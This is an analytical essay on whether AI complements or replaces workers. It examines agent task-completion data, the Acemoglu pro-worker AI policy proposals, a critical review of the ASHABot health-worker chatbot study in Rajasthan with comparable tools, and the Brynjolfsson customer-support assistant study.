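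Performance in ordinary work is lower. EconoTimes reports that the share of research tasks OpenAI's agents completed without human help rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. Between August and mid-October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not explain all of the rise. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's internal data with extrapolations from METR's chart of the length of task that AI can complete with 80% success. The extrapolated length for September was 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, which is therefore about 12 minutes.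 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's work and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

These results favour collaboration for now, but a firm may be able to automate with a tool that often fails if it has a cheap way to spot the failures. If automatic tests catch bad code, an agent that succeeds on 46% of tasks can attempt them all, and people need to do only the ones it fails. The economists' argument is strong for their own examples, such as surgery and investing, where a mistake does its damage before anyone can undo it, but it is much weaker for software.

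It is also stronger where quality is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below" it a year earlier.

More capable models also make better collaborators. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or a later model, Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results. A person worked on the task throughout, as the complement framing recommends, but needed about 45% less time. Whether a laboratory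 would respond by employing fewer researchers or by optimising more programs again depends on demand.

### Why the market might choose automation

Acemoglu and colleagues think that firms underinvest in collaborative tools, even though firms should want to buy them if they are so useful. They offer only "anecdotal evidence" of this. In the Brookings version of their paper, they write that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment", but in the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version they write more cautiously that these failures "may lead to underinvestment".

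The most precisely specified failure concerns rents, which are wages above what workers could earn elsewhere. Say a firm makes a product worth $100, pays its workers $60 and keeps $40, and those workers could earn $35 in other jobs. A machine that makes only $95 worth of the product and costs $45 would leave the owners with $50. The owners gain $10 by switching, so the firm automates, even though the workers lose $25 and the economy as a whole is worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms direct automation at tasks where workers earn rents, and suggest that managers in conflict with a union may automate to weaken it.

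The other failures Acemoglu and colleagues allege are on the developers' side. They argue that AI companies have built their businesses around selling to customers who want to cut costs, and that start-ups copy them because they hope to sell to the large companies or be bought by one. In their view, the field also treats machines that exceed all human abilities as its highest goal, an ideology that steers research away from tools for workers.

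Their nine policies begin with health care and education, where the state pays much of the bill. Officials could set goals for AI that supports nurses and teachers, and tie payments for care to those goals, since American government insurance programmes covered 43% of the $4.9 trillion that the country spent on health care in 2023. Acemoglu and colleagues also want to equalise taxes on hiring workers and on buying equipment or software, because the present code taxes hiring more heavily. They would enforce competition law more strictly against dominant AI firms, give workers a say in how employers use AI, and protect people when companies train models on their work without paying them. The remaining proposals are more AI expertise in government, research grants, prize competitions and looser occupational licensing.

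Gans calls this a "laundry list". Economists justified action on fossil fuels by identifying a cost, pollution, that market prices left out, and he wants them to identify a similar cost for AI before governments promote one kind over another. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, takes up his critique and adds that millions of business decisions shape how a technology affects jobs, which makes that effect hard to steer from Washington.

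The complaint is too sweeping. A tax code that favours software over staff is a distortion of the kind Gans asks for, and stricter competition policy does follow from the claim that a few firms set the direction for everyone else. Using people's work as training data without paying them is also a cost that the market leaves out. The complaint is fairer for prizes and government expertise, which would be reasonable policies whether or not the market was failing. The list also has no specific remedy for the failure that Acemoglu and colleagues describe most exactly, automation to capture workers' rents, although equal taxes and a stronger voice for workers might reduce it.

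The licensing proposal fits their framework worst. They want to let nurse practitioners with AI tools do tasks that the law reserves for doctors, and the American Medical Association has resisted changes of this kind for decades. This is expertise-levelling, which they class as ambiguous, and Gans says a doctor would hardly call it pro-worker. The change may still help patients and nurses more than anything else on the list, for the reason Gans gives in defence of schools.

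## ASHABot, a chatbot for village health workers and their supervisors

Nearly a million women called Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs, do much of the everyday public health work in rural India. They begin with three or four weeks of training, and each looks after about 1,000 people in the village where she lives. They visit pregnant women, help with check-ups and deliveries, monitor newborns, and advise families on vaccination, contraception and anaemia. The government treats them as volunteers and pays them by the task.

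An ASHA with a question is supposed to take it to her Auxiliary Nurse-Midwife (ANM), a government employee with 18 months of training who supervises the ASHAs of several villages. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) explains why this often fails. In Salumbar, a district of Rajasthan, one or two ANMs run a small clinic for four or five villages, and ASHAs usually see their ANM once a week. A monthly meeting led by a doctor leaves little time for individual questions. ANMs don't always know the answer, and ASHAs may be too embarrassed to ask them about sexual health.

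Microsoft Research and Khushi Baby, a non-profit that works on public health in Rajasthan, built ASHABot to answer these questions. It is a useful case for the complement framing because it affects two groups of workers differently. ASHAs ask it questions, and the ANMs who used to answer them now answer only those it can't.

### From a WhatsApp message to an answer

ASHAs use ASHABot through WhatsApp, which they already have and use. They can type a question in Hindi, record it as a voice message, or tap one of the related questions that ASHABot suggests. The system converts speech to text, translates the question into English, and searches a knowledge base curated by doctors. GPT-4 then writes an answer from the search results. The knowledge base started with the government's seven-part training module for ASHAs. Khushi Baby then collected 197 questions that ASHAs often ask, found that ASHABot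 could not answer 76, and added documents on the missing topics.

If the knowledge base holds no answer, ASHABot replies "I don't know" and asks several ANMs whether they are willing to help. Those who accept see the question and reply by text or voice. Once at least three relevant replies arrive, a language model combines them into one answer, using the majority view if they conflict, and ASHABot sends it to the ASHA without the ANMs' names. If there are too few replies or a tie, ASHABot asks more ANMs. Doctors on the research team can then add the answer to the knowledge base, which makes it less likely that ANMs will be asked the same question again.

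ASHABot uses a vote because ANMs are not doctors. If each of three ANMs is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 90% of the time, but voting does not correct mistakes they share.

ASHABot grew out of a chatbot for cataract patients in which a doctor checks every answer. Ramjee and colleagues dropped that check because ANMs were already overstretched. ASHABot still has experts in the loop, but they see only the questions it declines, not the ones it answers incorrectly. During the study, the research team monitored the answers instead.

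In a pilot, testers asked 374 questions. ASHABot answered 290 accurately, though 17 of those answers were incomplete, got nine wrong, and replied "I don't know" to the other 75. Three of the nine errors came from inconsistencies in government documents, such as conflicting doses. Many of the "I don't know" replies came from language problems. For example, the system had translated "ASHA" as "hope", its meaning in Hindi. Two doctors on the team also rated samples of 63 and 100 answers, and their average accuracy scores were 94% and 85%.

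### 107 days in Salumbar

Twenty ASHAs and 15 ANMs then used ASHABot for 107 days between May and August 2024. The ASHAs sent 1,761 messages. After excluding small talk and messages lost to a software bug, 1,612 clinical questions remained.

| What happened to the question | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ASHABot answered it from the knowledge base | 1,348 | 83.6% |
| "I don't know", then an answer agreed by ANMs | 19 | 1.2% |
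| "I don't know", and no agreed answer | 245 | 15.2% |

One ASHA sent 555 messages, nearly a third of the total, and two sent none. ASHAs tapped 1,040 suggested questions, recorded 470 voice messages and typed 251 texts. Several found it hard to phrase follow-up questions, and the suggestions introduced them to terms such as toxoplasmosis. Because ASHABot suggested most of the questions it answered, the number of questions is a poor measure of what ASHAs needed to know.

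Voice messages worked less well. They made up 38% of the questions that ASHABot passed on to ANMs, which implies that it failed on more than a fifth of spoken questions and at most one in seven of the others. Regional dialects and background noise partly caused the failures. Some ASHAs relied on voice because they had trouble reading or typing Hindi, so the tool was less reliable for those with the least schooling. A few stopped asking important questions by voice. One of them took such questions to her ANM because she feared that a misheard word could lead her to give the wrong vaccine.

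The human backup rarely produced an answer. ASHABot sent the ANMs 6,915 prompts about the 264 questions it could not answer, an average of 461 for each ANM, so they must have received repeated requests about the same questions. They accepted 1,491 of the prompts and sent 788 messages in reply, but only 19 questions ended in a consensus answer. Those answers took 59 hours on average, by which time the ASHAs had usually found the answer another way.

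The requirement for three replies explains part of this. Questions received 2.28 replies on average, and an ASHA whose question got two good replies was sent neither. A single reply, labelled as one nurse's opinion, might have served her better than none. This would remove the safeguard of the vote, but the vote protected very few people because only 7% of questions reached consensus.

### Why the ANMs did not answer

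After two months, the researchers interviewed 10 of the 15 ANMs. The ANMs received no pay for answering the health workers' questions, and most saw it as one more online task on top of their other work. Some thought the questions were too basic. One asked why women with so many years of experience were sending "silly questions" about pregnancy and vaccinations.

Others worried about looking ignorant themselves. "Everyone will know that I don't know the answer," one said, even though ASHAs never saw who had replied. Most ANMs ignored questions they couldn't answer, because they did not want to admit on record that they didn't know. Many questions also lacked context. An ASHA would ask for the dose of a medicine without saying whether it was for the mother or the newborn, or ask how long a pregnant woman could safely walk, which depends on the pregnancy. ASHABot gave the ANM no way to ask for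 these details. Listening to voice messages in public was awkward. Every reply, right or wrong, produced the same automatic thank-you, though ANMs would have liked to know whether they had been correct.

A few ANMs benefited. The most active, who sent 244 messages, treated the questions as a challenge and asked a hospital doctor about the precautions for eye donation. Two neighbors researched folic acid together. But in general, ASHABot answered the easy questions and created a new task, writing answers to the hard ones, that nobody had set aside time or money for. Economists who count new human tasks as a gain for workers assume that the tasks are paid.

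### Mistakes ASHAs would not admit to a supervisor

ASHAs had good reason to avoid asking their supervisors for help. Some had been scolded for not knowing basic things, and older ASHAs disliked asking younger ANMs. ASHAs could ask ASHABot about vaginal discharge, which one said she could not raise with a male doctor. They could also ask it as many follow-up questions as they liked, while an ANM might only name the medicine.

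One ASHA described a crowded day on which she swapped the vaccines of two children, aged two and a half and three and a half months. She asked ASHABot, which replied that the children could have the missed vaccines the following month. She stopped worrying, and said that otherwise she would have gone back to both homes repeatedly to check on the children.

The researchers rightly present this as an example of how comfortable it is to ask without being judged, but it is also a medication error that apparently never reached a supervisor. A health service catches harm partly through follow-up visits after a mix-up and through supervisors who notice that crowded sessions cause mix-ups. The researchers kept ASHAs' conversations from the ANMs so that ASHAs would speak freely, and it is hard to see what else they could have done, but an ANM cannot correct a practice she never hears about.

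Some ASHAs did not believe their questions were private. One typed a question about menstruation and deleted it because she assumed the male field worker who had introduced her to ASHABot was writing the replies. Another wanted to ask about domestic violence but feared that someone could trace the question to her.

### Whom the ASHAs believed

ASHAs first tested ASHABot on questions they could already answer. They sometimes compared its replies with a handbook or a doctor's opinion, found them correct, and gradually checked less. They told interviewers that if ASHABot and their ANM disagreed, they would be inclined to go with ASHABot. Its welcome messages mentioned Khushi Baby's partnership with the state health ministry, and one ASHA said that whatever the government says is correct. ANMs had only a little more schooling than ASHAs, and ASHAs had seen them make mistakes. One ASHA had reported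 her ANM to a doctor for giving a deworming drug too early in a pregnancy.

In the one recorded case where an ASHA had to choose between ASHABot and her ANM, she sided with the ANM. The ASHA, the most active user, believed that women should take iron tablets at night after food. ASHABot recommended mornings on an empty stomach, but her ANM agreed with her. Ramjee and colleagues say that ASHABot was right. If so, the ASHA and her supervisor held the same wrong belief, and three ANMs with that belief would have voted it into the knowledge base unless a doctor stopped them.

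The same ASHA rejected one other answer, which said that her duties included helping victims of violence get medical care and legal aid. She thought her role was limited to health, but the researchers again say that ASHABot was correct.

The other 17 ASHAs interviewed reported no inconsistency in the chatbot's answers, but they may have missed errors. If the field answers were as accurate as those in the pilot and in the doctors' ratings, about 40 to 200 of the 1,348 automatic answers contained an error, though many of these may have been trivial.

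### A supplement or a replacement?

Ramjee and colleagues conclude that developers should present such chatbots as fallible supplements, not as replacements for supervisors. They write that technology cannot replace human judgement and care, and that chatbots should "amplify human intent and capacity", a phrase they take from Toyama.

As a message to users, this had already failed in the researchers' own study. In a training session of about 15 minutes, a field worker told every ASHA that ASHABot could be wrong and that she should consult her ANM if unsure. The researchers acknowledge that some still came to rely on it too much. The ministry's name in the welcome messages worked against the warning. The only two answers that an ASHA is known to have overruled were, by the researchers' account, correct. This is a very small sample, but a general warning can encourage that kind of mistake.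 Marking the answers that rest on thin or conflicting documents would at least show an ASHA where to be careful.

The fallback that the message recommends is also untested, because nobody compared ASHABot's accuracy with that of the ANMs, the supervisors whom ASHAs were supposed to consult. The researchers could have done this, since doctors, ANMs and more senior nurses had each written answers to the same 50 questions, but they used all three sets as reference answers for grading ASHABot. If doctors had graded the ANMs' answers and ASHABot's together, without knowing which was which, the study would have shown when it makes sense to ask the supervisor.

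The conclusion is only partly right about what happened to supervisors. ASHABot answered five out of six clinical questions, which is work ANMs did before. The ASHAs were shifting towards the chatbot, preferred its fuller explanations and trusted it more. The researchers report that nobody saw it as a replacement for ANMs' feedback and support, or as a threat to their authority. But their own interviews contradict the claim about authority, at least on medical knowledge.

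The ASHABot paper argues that ANMs give ASHAs mentorship, emotional support and guidance in messy situations, which a chatbot doesn't provide. This may be right, but the study didn't measure any of these things. Nobody counted how often ASHAs called or visited their ANMs before and during the study, or asked both groups to record what they talked about. The paper's account of daily life in Salumbar suggests that ASHAs find emotional support in informal WhatsApp groups with one another, where they discuss low pay and heavy workloads. It mostly describes ANMs as impatient.

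Questions may also lead to mentoring. An ASHA who goes to the clinic to ask about iron doses may end up talking about a family that won't let her in. If she no longer needs to go, that conversation may not happen, even if everyone agrees that mentoring is important and that the chatbot can't do it. The chatbot could instead increase mentoring, since an ANM with fewer basic questions to answer has more time for difficult families. The study can't show which happened, because it had no comparison group of ASHAs without the chatbot.

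Other features of the study probably made the results look better. The researchers interviewed only ASHAs who had asked at least 10 questions and ANMs who had given at least two answers, which excluded the five ANMs who had contributed least. Khushi Baby and Microsoft built the tool, paid for the study and supplied most of the researchers. A field worker from Khushi Baby phoned the participants regularly to encourage them. Some ASHAs sent as many questions as they could because they thought somebody was evaluating them. When ASHABot asked whether an answer had been helpful, 96% of the responses were "yes", but these women found it hard to criticise people in authority. Ramjee and colleagues call the work exploratory and mention several of these limits.

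No one measured the health of mothers or children, which the system exists to improve. Such trials are possible. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports one that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya to work with or without a language model, then tracked their patients' outcomes. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to record community health workers' consultations in Rwanda and assess whether a language model could improve the workers' decisions.

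ASHABot complemented the ASHA's work but did one of the ANM's tasks, answering ASHAs' questions, in her place. The ASHA still made the visits, gave the advice and dealt with the family, and she knew more when she did so. The effect on jobs isn't yet clear, because the government decides how many ANMs to employ. A state that thinks a chatbot can answer ASHAs' questions might use it to fill gaps in supervision or to leave posts vacant.

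### From 20 ASHAs towards a million

Microsoft Research's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers* (2025) reports that by June 2025, 869 ASHAs had joined and had sent more than 24,000 messages. All the users were in Udaipur, one of Rajasthan's 50 districts, and the long-term goal was to reach all one million ASHAs in the country. The article describes ASHABot as a tool that "amplifies" human knowledge and does not replace it.

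That is about 28 messages per ASHA, compared with 88 in the study, or 63 without the heaviest user. The periods differ, and many of the 869 may have joined recently, but use would also be expected to fall once no field worker was phoning everybody to encourage them. Some ASHAs had used the chatbot only once or twice, and some still preferred to call people they knew.

Microsoft Research also writes that when ASHABot has no answer, a group of nurses supplies one "within hours". In the field study, answers took more than two days on average, and 93% of such questions never got an agreed answer. The team may have improved the process since, but the article gives no figures. Someone who read only the article would think that a human expert answers every question the chatbot can't.

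Khushi Baby has since put forward other AI projects. In December 2026 its home page listed a tool that screens for anaemia from a photograph of the inner eyelid, another that answers officials' questions about health data, and Sangam AI, a call centre. It did not list ASHABot, though that is weak evidence that the chatbot has been dropped. Sangam AI ranks the families who most need a call, phones them in their own language, and passes difficult cases to a person. Until now, people have done much of this work. Khushi Baby's *Programs* reports that human callers in Nandurbar district, Maharashtra, stay in contact with more than 90% of high-risk mothers and infants. The organisation has better evidence for this kind of follow-up than for its chatbot, since it cites a randomised trial in which targeted follow-up improved full infant immunisation by 12%. An AI that makes the calls itself takes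 over the caller's work in a way that ASHABot never took over the ASHA's.

### Who answers when the chatbot cannot

Other organisations have built similar chatbots but handle the questions that the software can't answer differently. The Indian non-profit ARMMAN runs one for ANMs, who use it for high-risk pregnancies, for example to find out when high blood pressure becomes dangerous. IDR's *Can AI chatbots fix India's healthcare gap* reports that ARMMAN's chatbots for ANMs and for pregnant women operate in 31 districts of three states. Unanswered questions go to doctors and public health experts on ARMMAN's staff, whereas ANMs served as the experts for ASHABot.

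Paying people to answer is the obvious remedy for what went wrong in Salumbar, although ARMMAN has not published how quickly its experts reply. Its experts also review answers the chatbot has already given, which ASHABot's ANMs never did. They reviewed all of the first 500 queries in two states and now review 5% each month. Reviewing a sample is cheaper and can show whether accuracy is falling, but it will miss most individual errors.

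The timing of human support matters as well as pay. Ipas Development Foundation runs Disha Didi, a menu-based chatbot on sexual health for teenage girls. Disha Didi first sent unresolved questions to a human counsellor by chat, but the girls were often offline by the time the counsellor appeared. Ipas replaced the chat with a telephone helpline open from 7am to 7pm. ASHABot had a similar mismatch. ASHAs sent 37% of their messages between 5am and 9am, and ANMs sent no replies after 5pm.

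Most of the other tools have little evidence behind them beyond usage figures. Wadhwani AI's *An AI Assistant for Frontline Health Workers* reports that its assistant HealthVaani had 801 users and 14,671 queries across six states, or about 18 queries each. For *Stakeholder Experiences With the Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine Chatbot*, Kaur, Ray and colleagues (2026) interviewed officials and held group discussions with 74 ANMs in four states. The ANMs liked the chatbot, found it easy to use and wanted it to cover more situations, such as children who had missed doses. Like the ASHABot study, this one came largely from the organisation behind the tool, and it did not test whether the ANMs knew more or vaccinated better.

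Kaur and colleagues call their chatbot a complement to training. India introduced the vaccine nationwide during the COVID-19 pandemic, when most training sessions took place partly or wholly online, and monitors then found that ANMs lacked the knowledge they needed. The ANMs' accounts suggest that the chatbot was especially useful where training was late or had not happened at all. In those places it was a substitute for classroom training rather than a complement to it, and probably better than nothing.

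The George Institute's *AI for Community Health Workers in India* describes SMARThealth GPT, a chatbot that the institute and the University of Oxford developed for ASHAs in Haryana and Telangana. To find out what ASHAs wanted, the designers had groups of them sort 130 possible questions by how often they came up in practice. But earlier interviews had found that ASHAs needed continuous training and supervision, and a chatbot that gives access to guidelines meets only part of that need. Because it is much cheaper than hiring supervisors, governments may be tempted to offer nothing more.

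### A chatbot for the supervisor

In Zanzibar, the non-profit D-tree worked with the government on a chatbot that supports community health supervisors instead of bypassing them. Each month, supervisors review health data, look for trends such as a rise in diarrhoea, find the relevant protocols, and explain all of this to community health workers at a meeting. D-tree's *The chatbot changing community health supervision in Zanzibar* describes a Swahili-language WhatsApp tool that does the preparation. It reviews the month's data, flags a rise in cases, and asks the supervisor whether she wants to explore the causes. If she does, it sends her an agenda, talking points, and the protocols and pictures to share.

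The supervisor still runs the meeting and answers the questions. She is better placed than Salumbar's ANMs, who got requests for help from ASHABot but nothing useful in return. This tool is meant to spare her the ANMs' worry about appearing ignorant. It also preserves the meeting, where mentoring might happen, but it doesn't help a health worker who is too ashamed to ask a question in front of her colleagues. Many ASHAs in Salumbar valued ASHABot as a private place for such questions, and a programme could offer both tools.

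The evidence from D-tree's pilot is thinner than ASHABot's. All the supervisors in the pilot reported feeling fully prepared for their meetings, and 95% felt more confident about answering questions accurately. D-tree does not say how many supervisors took part, and, as with the ASHAs who noticed no errors, their confidence does not show that they were right. D-tree expects health outcomes to improve and promises to monitor them. It hopes to reach every community health supervisor in Zanzibar.

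The tool takes over the skilled, analytical part of a supervisor's job, which is reading a month of case data and matching it to a protocol, and leaves the supervisor to read out talking points. Supervisors who no longer practise the analysis may lose the ability to notice when the software's analysis is wrong. D-tree has chosen to keep supervisors between the software and the health workers, but a government using the same technology could appoint supervisors with less training or send the talking points straight to the health workers' phones.

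### Persuasion and paperwork

ASHAs spend much of their time on conversations in which information is only part of the difficulty. For example, a woman may want to postpone another pregnancy while her mother-in-law wants a grandson. In a study by Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), *We Are Tired of Explaining*, a member of Khushi Baby phoned 20 experienced ASHAs in southern Rajasthan without warning, playing a woman who wanted family planning advice and raising scripted worries. The ASHAs often responded by returning to health risks, denying the worry, promising unspecified help or listing contraceptive methods with little explanation. Fewer responses took the worry seriously or left the decision to the caller.

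A chatbot that supplies more health information helps least with this part of the job. If it answers the factual questions, ASHAs are left with the conversations they are least trained for. Sehgal and colleagues propose that AI play the reluctant woman so that ASHAs can practise, and that the feedback describe what the ASHA did without prescribing a correct reply. AI would then do some of a trainer's work for a service that could never afford enough trainers.

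They also want developers to keep AI out of real conversations with families. Several ASHAs who tried their prototype suggested playing its voice to them. ASHABot's users already do this, and Microsoft Research reports it as a success that the voice messages have helped persuade hesitant women to start long-acting contraception. In Salumbar, one ASHA showed two women an answer explaining that a contraceptive injection does not cause infertility, and both came for it the next morning. Correcting their false belief served them well. But India has a history of coercive population control, and ASHAs are paid for each sterilisation client. By Sehgal and colleagues' standard, a woman who understands her options has been well advised even if she declines. An official-sounding voice, played by someone with a financial stake in her decision, makes it harder for her to decline.

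The style of a chatbot's answers also affects how much ASHAs trust it. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots (2025)* tested different framings with ASHAs, including stories told by a relatable peer and messages about what the authorities approve. According to Sehgal and colleagues' summary, ASHAs preferred the stories to plain information but relied on them uncritically when the situation was ambiguous. Telling users that a chatbot is only a supplement may therefore matter less than the style of its answers.

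Paperwork might be the task ASHAs would most like to hand over. Khushi Baby estimates that a community health worker spends more than 50 hours a month on data entry, spread over more than ten paper registers and apps. That is over eight working days for ASHAs in Salumbar, who usually work six hours a day. Jamison, Ganjoo and colleagues (2025), in *More work for ASHAs*, interviewed 22 health workers in Varanasi who said that incompatible digital systems had added to the burden. New Lines Magazine's *India's digital health push is overworking its front line women* describes ASHAs updating records late into the night without proper pay, most of them on phones and data plans they had bought themselves.

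Fully automating these records would give ASHAs more time with families and remove a task for which they are barely paid. The advice to keep a person in the task makes little sense here, except for checking the entries. In March 2026, Thane, a district in Maharashtra, launched an app that combines record-keeping with a chatbot, and officials expect it to improve data and reduce deaths (Sayyed, 2026, *Thane District Launches 'ASHA Sparsh' App*). Combining the two is convenient, but an ASHA then has to ask embarrassing questions in the same app that her employer uses to track her visits. In Salumbar, some ASHAs held back questions because they suspected that Khushi Baby was watching.

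## Customer support, from assisting workers to replacing them

Nobody recorded how much of their supervisors' time the ASHAs in Salumbar used before and after the chatbot was introduced. Customer support has better records, because software logs each chat, its length and often its outcome. Companies have also made extensive use of AI both to assist support workers and to replace them. The software company that had the 15% productivity gain gave its workers an assistant, while Klarna, Salesforce and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia used AI to answer customers directly.

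### How the assistant learned from the best workers

The company sells software for running a small business. Its support workers answer American owners' questions about payroll, taxes or lost passwords. Most of them work in offices in the Philippines, and many are employed by outsourcing firms. A chat lasts about 40 minutes, much of it spent diagnosing the problem. The best workers ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which takes longer at first but keeps them from solving the wrong problem.

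Few people stay in such jobs long enough to get that good. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of support workers leave each year and that each departure costs the firm $10,000 to $20,000.

An outside AI firm built the assistant on a model from OpenAI's GPT family, about two years before ChatGPT came out, and trained it further on the company's past chats. Labels on the chats recorded whether the worker had solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the company rated that worker a top performer. The firm also trained the model to favour replies that expressed empathy and pointed to the right technical document. Nobody had to write down what the top performers did. That would have been difficult because much of their skill is tacit, and few could turn what they know about calming an angry customer, for example, into rules.

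The assistant showed its suggestions only to the worker, along with links to internal documents. It offered nothing when it had too little training data for a situation, and on a normal day 30% to 40% of chats got no suggestion. A wrong suggestion could reach a customer only if a worker chose to send it. Air Canada had no such check on a chatbot that made up a refund policy. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that the airline had to refund the customer $880, despite arguing that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's actions.

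### What the 15% measures

The company introduced the assistant mostly between the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. The rollout was slow because the AI firm had only two people to run the three-hour training sessions and the company had a fixed budget for licences. Managers also avoided sending a whole team to training at once, to keep customers from waiting, so people on the same team got the tool at different times. On average, 5% of a team's active workers had it in October 2020, and about 70% did by January 2021. The tool was used by 1,636 workers, and the data cover three million chats.

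This staggering lets the researchers compare workers who had the assistant in a given month with others who did not have it yet. Their model is roughly

issues resolved per hour = month effect + worker effect + β × (has the assistant) + tenure effect + error

The month effect absorbs anything that affected all workers, such as tax season. The worker effect absorbs lasting differences between people, so β, the effect of the assistant, is estimated from how each worker's performance changed. These controls matter because workers who later got the assistant already resolved 2.0 issues an hour before it arrived, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. The estimated gain is 24% without the worker and tenure effects and 15%, or 0.30 more issues an hour, with them.

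Managers chose who trained first, and they might have picked people who were about to improve anyway. To check this, the researchers used the date each worker's team started, which no single worker's prospects are likely to have influenced, and got a larger estimate of 0.55 issues an hour. A small randomised pilot in August 2020 also points to a gain similar in size to the main result. But the researchers could identify only the 22 people who received the tool, so they had to compare them with the rest of the workforce and lost most of the benefit of randomising.

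Most of the 15% gain came from speed. Chats became 8.5% shorter, and workers handled more at once. The share of problems they solved rose 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which was not statistically significant. Customers were as likely as before to recommend the service.

### Novices, top performers and copied habits

Gains varied widely around the average. The assistant raised issues resolved per hour by 36% for the fifth of workers with the weakest records and made no difference for the strongest fifth. Tenure had a separate effect. Workers in their first month resolved about 0.7 more issues an hour, while those with more than a year of experience gained nothing.

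New workers without the assistant took eight to ten months to go from resolving about 1.8 issues an hour to 2.5. Those who had it from the start reached 2.5 in two months and were above 3 after five. This shortens an expensive training period for the company, and it reduces the advantage of experienced workers, since a recent recruit can now resolve as many issues in an hour as they can.

The text of the chats changed too. The researchers turned each worker's messages into numerical representations of their meaning and measured how similar the messages were, on a scale where 1 means the same. The similarity between weak and strong workers' chats rose from 0.55 before the assistant to 0.61 after it. This change is larger than it looks, because even one worker's chats from one month to the next scored only about 0.67. Weak workers' chats changed more than strong workers' did, so weak workers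 probably came to write more like the best. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because customers' questions can also change.

The best workers' quality fell slightly, both in problems solved and in customer satisfaction. They may have accepted passable suggestions when they could have written something better themselves. On average, workers followed 38% of suggestions. Experienced workers were sceptical at first, but within five months they followed suggestions as often as novices did. The workers who followed the most suggestions in their first month gained close to 25%, while those who followed the fewest gained 10%. People may follow advice more when it happens to help them, so this difference doesn't show that the sceptics should have followed more suggestions.

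The assistant also helped more on topics that workers knew less well. It had the most training data on payroll and account access, which made up half of all chats, and it shortened those chats by about 10%. It shortened chats on moderately rare topics by 14%, and those on the rarest topics, where the model also had few examples, by 11%. A novice already knows how to reset a password but may never have set up a deduction from an employee's wages for child support. A company that looked only at the model's accuracy would have expected the largest gains on the most common questions.

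### Learning from a tool that breaks down

A worker who is faster with an assistant may have learned something or may only be passing on its answers. The researchers used the assistant's occasional outages to check which. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer at the AI firm crashed the system during a test, and almost no chats received suggestions for several hours.

Workers who lost the tool in an outage within about a month of first getting it were hardly faster than before they had it. Those who lost it after three months handled chats noticeably faster, even without its help. The gain appeared among people who had followed many suggestions from the start, while people who had mostly ignored them showed no improvement during outages. The researchers think workers learn by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts.

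This is encouraging evidence against the fear that assistance always erodes skill. The estimates are noisy, though, because outages were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats. The researchers could measure only how long chats lasted during an outage, and a quick chat doesn't always solve the problem. Outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, so we can't learn from them what happens to a worker who leaves for a company without the tool. Workers were also compared only with their own earlier performance, which tells us little about recruits who have never done the job unaided.

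### Fewer requests for a manager

Customers ask for a manager when they think a worker lacks the skill to help them. This happened in about 6% of chats before the assistant was introduced, and access to it gradually reduced the rate by almost a quarter, apparently most among less skilled workers. Customers also became friendlier. A program that scores text from −1 (hostile) to 1 (warm) gave their messages an average of 0.14 before the assistant was introduced, and access to it raised the average by 0.18.

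Requests for a manager fell by a quarter per chat, but the total falls by less if the company keeps all its workers, because each worker handles more chats. A worker who used to handle 100 chats in a given time generated about six requests. With the assistant, the same worker handles about 115 chats in that time, which at the new rate of 4.5% generate 5.2 requests, or about 14% fewer. If customers send no more chats than before and the company cuts working hours to match, managers get the full reduction of a quarter and have fewer people to manage. These figures count requests, and the researchers had no data on how many conversations managers actually took over.

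Managers will probably miss coaching more than handling angry customers, because coaching makes them mentors. According to an industry estimate in the study, the average support-centre supervisor spends at least 20 hours a week coaching weaker workers. At the software company, managers reviewed a few chats with each worker once a week. They were often short of time and sometimes said little more than that the worker should be quicker. The assistant suggested specific wording during far more chats, and it seems to have coached the weakest workers better than managers did.

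So the tool relieved managers of one task and took over part of another. How the company used the saved time is unknown. Managers could have used the weekly session for topics the assistant could not have learned from old chats, such as a bug that appeared that morning or a change in tax law, which managers already covered. The company could equally have given each manager a larger team. Records of managers' hours, team sizes and promotions would settle the question, but the study has none.

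Newer workers became less likely to quit. The monthly data suggest that attrition among those with under six months in the job fell by about 10 percentage points, from a rate of 25%. The researchers trust this result less than the others because the company may have given the tool to people it expected to stay.

### Who gets paid for the 15%

The workers earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets, which managers said made up 20% to 40% of take-home pay. The researchers had no pay records, but managers told them that bonuses had probably risen with the assistant. Managers also said that companies commonly raise targets once too many people hit them. If this company did so, the best workers would have to work harder for the same bonus, because the assistant had not made them faster.

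Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not observe total employment either, but they calculate that the company could deal with the same number of problems using 12% fewer hours of work. That is close to the 13 jobs in 100 that the invented company lost when its customers' demand for answers did not grow. They point out that shorter queues and better answers might bring in customers who had given up on asking for help. They also mention new tasks, such as reviewing the AI's suggestions and writing better ones, which one manager told them some support centres already give to their strongest workers.

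That new task raises the question of who owns the skill. Top performers wrote many of the chats from which the assistant learned. Their employer then benefited from their methods in every novice's work, while their own advantage over novices shrank. The researchers ask whether companies should pay workers for this, partly because the best workers produce less new material for later versions of the model to learn from when they accept suggestions instead of writing their own replies. The model showed no sign of getting worse during the study, but the study covered only a short period.

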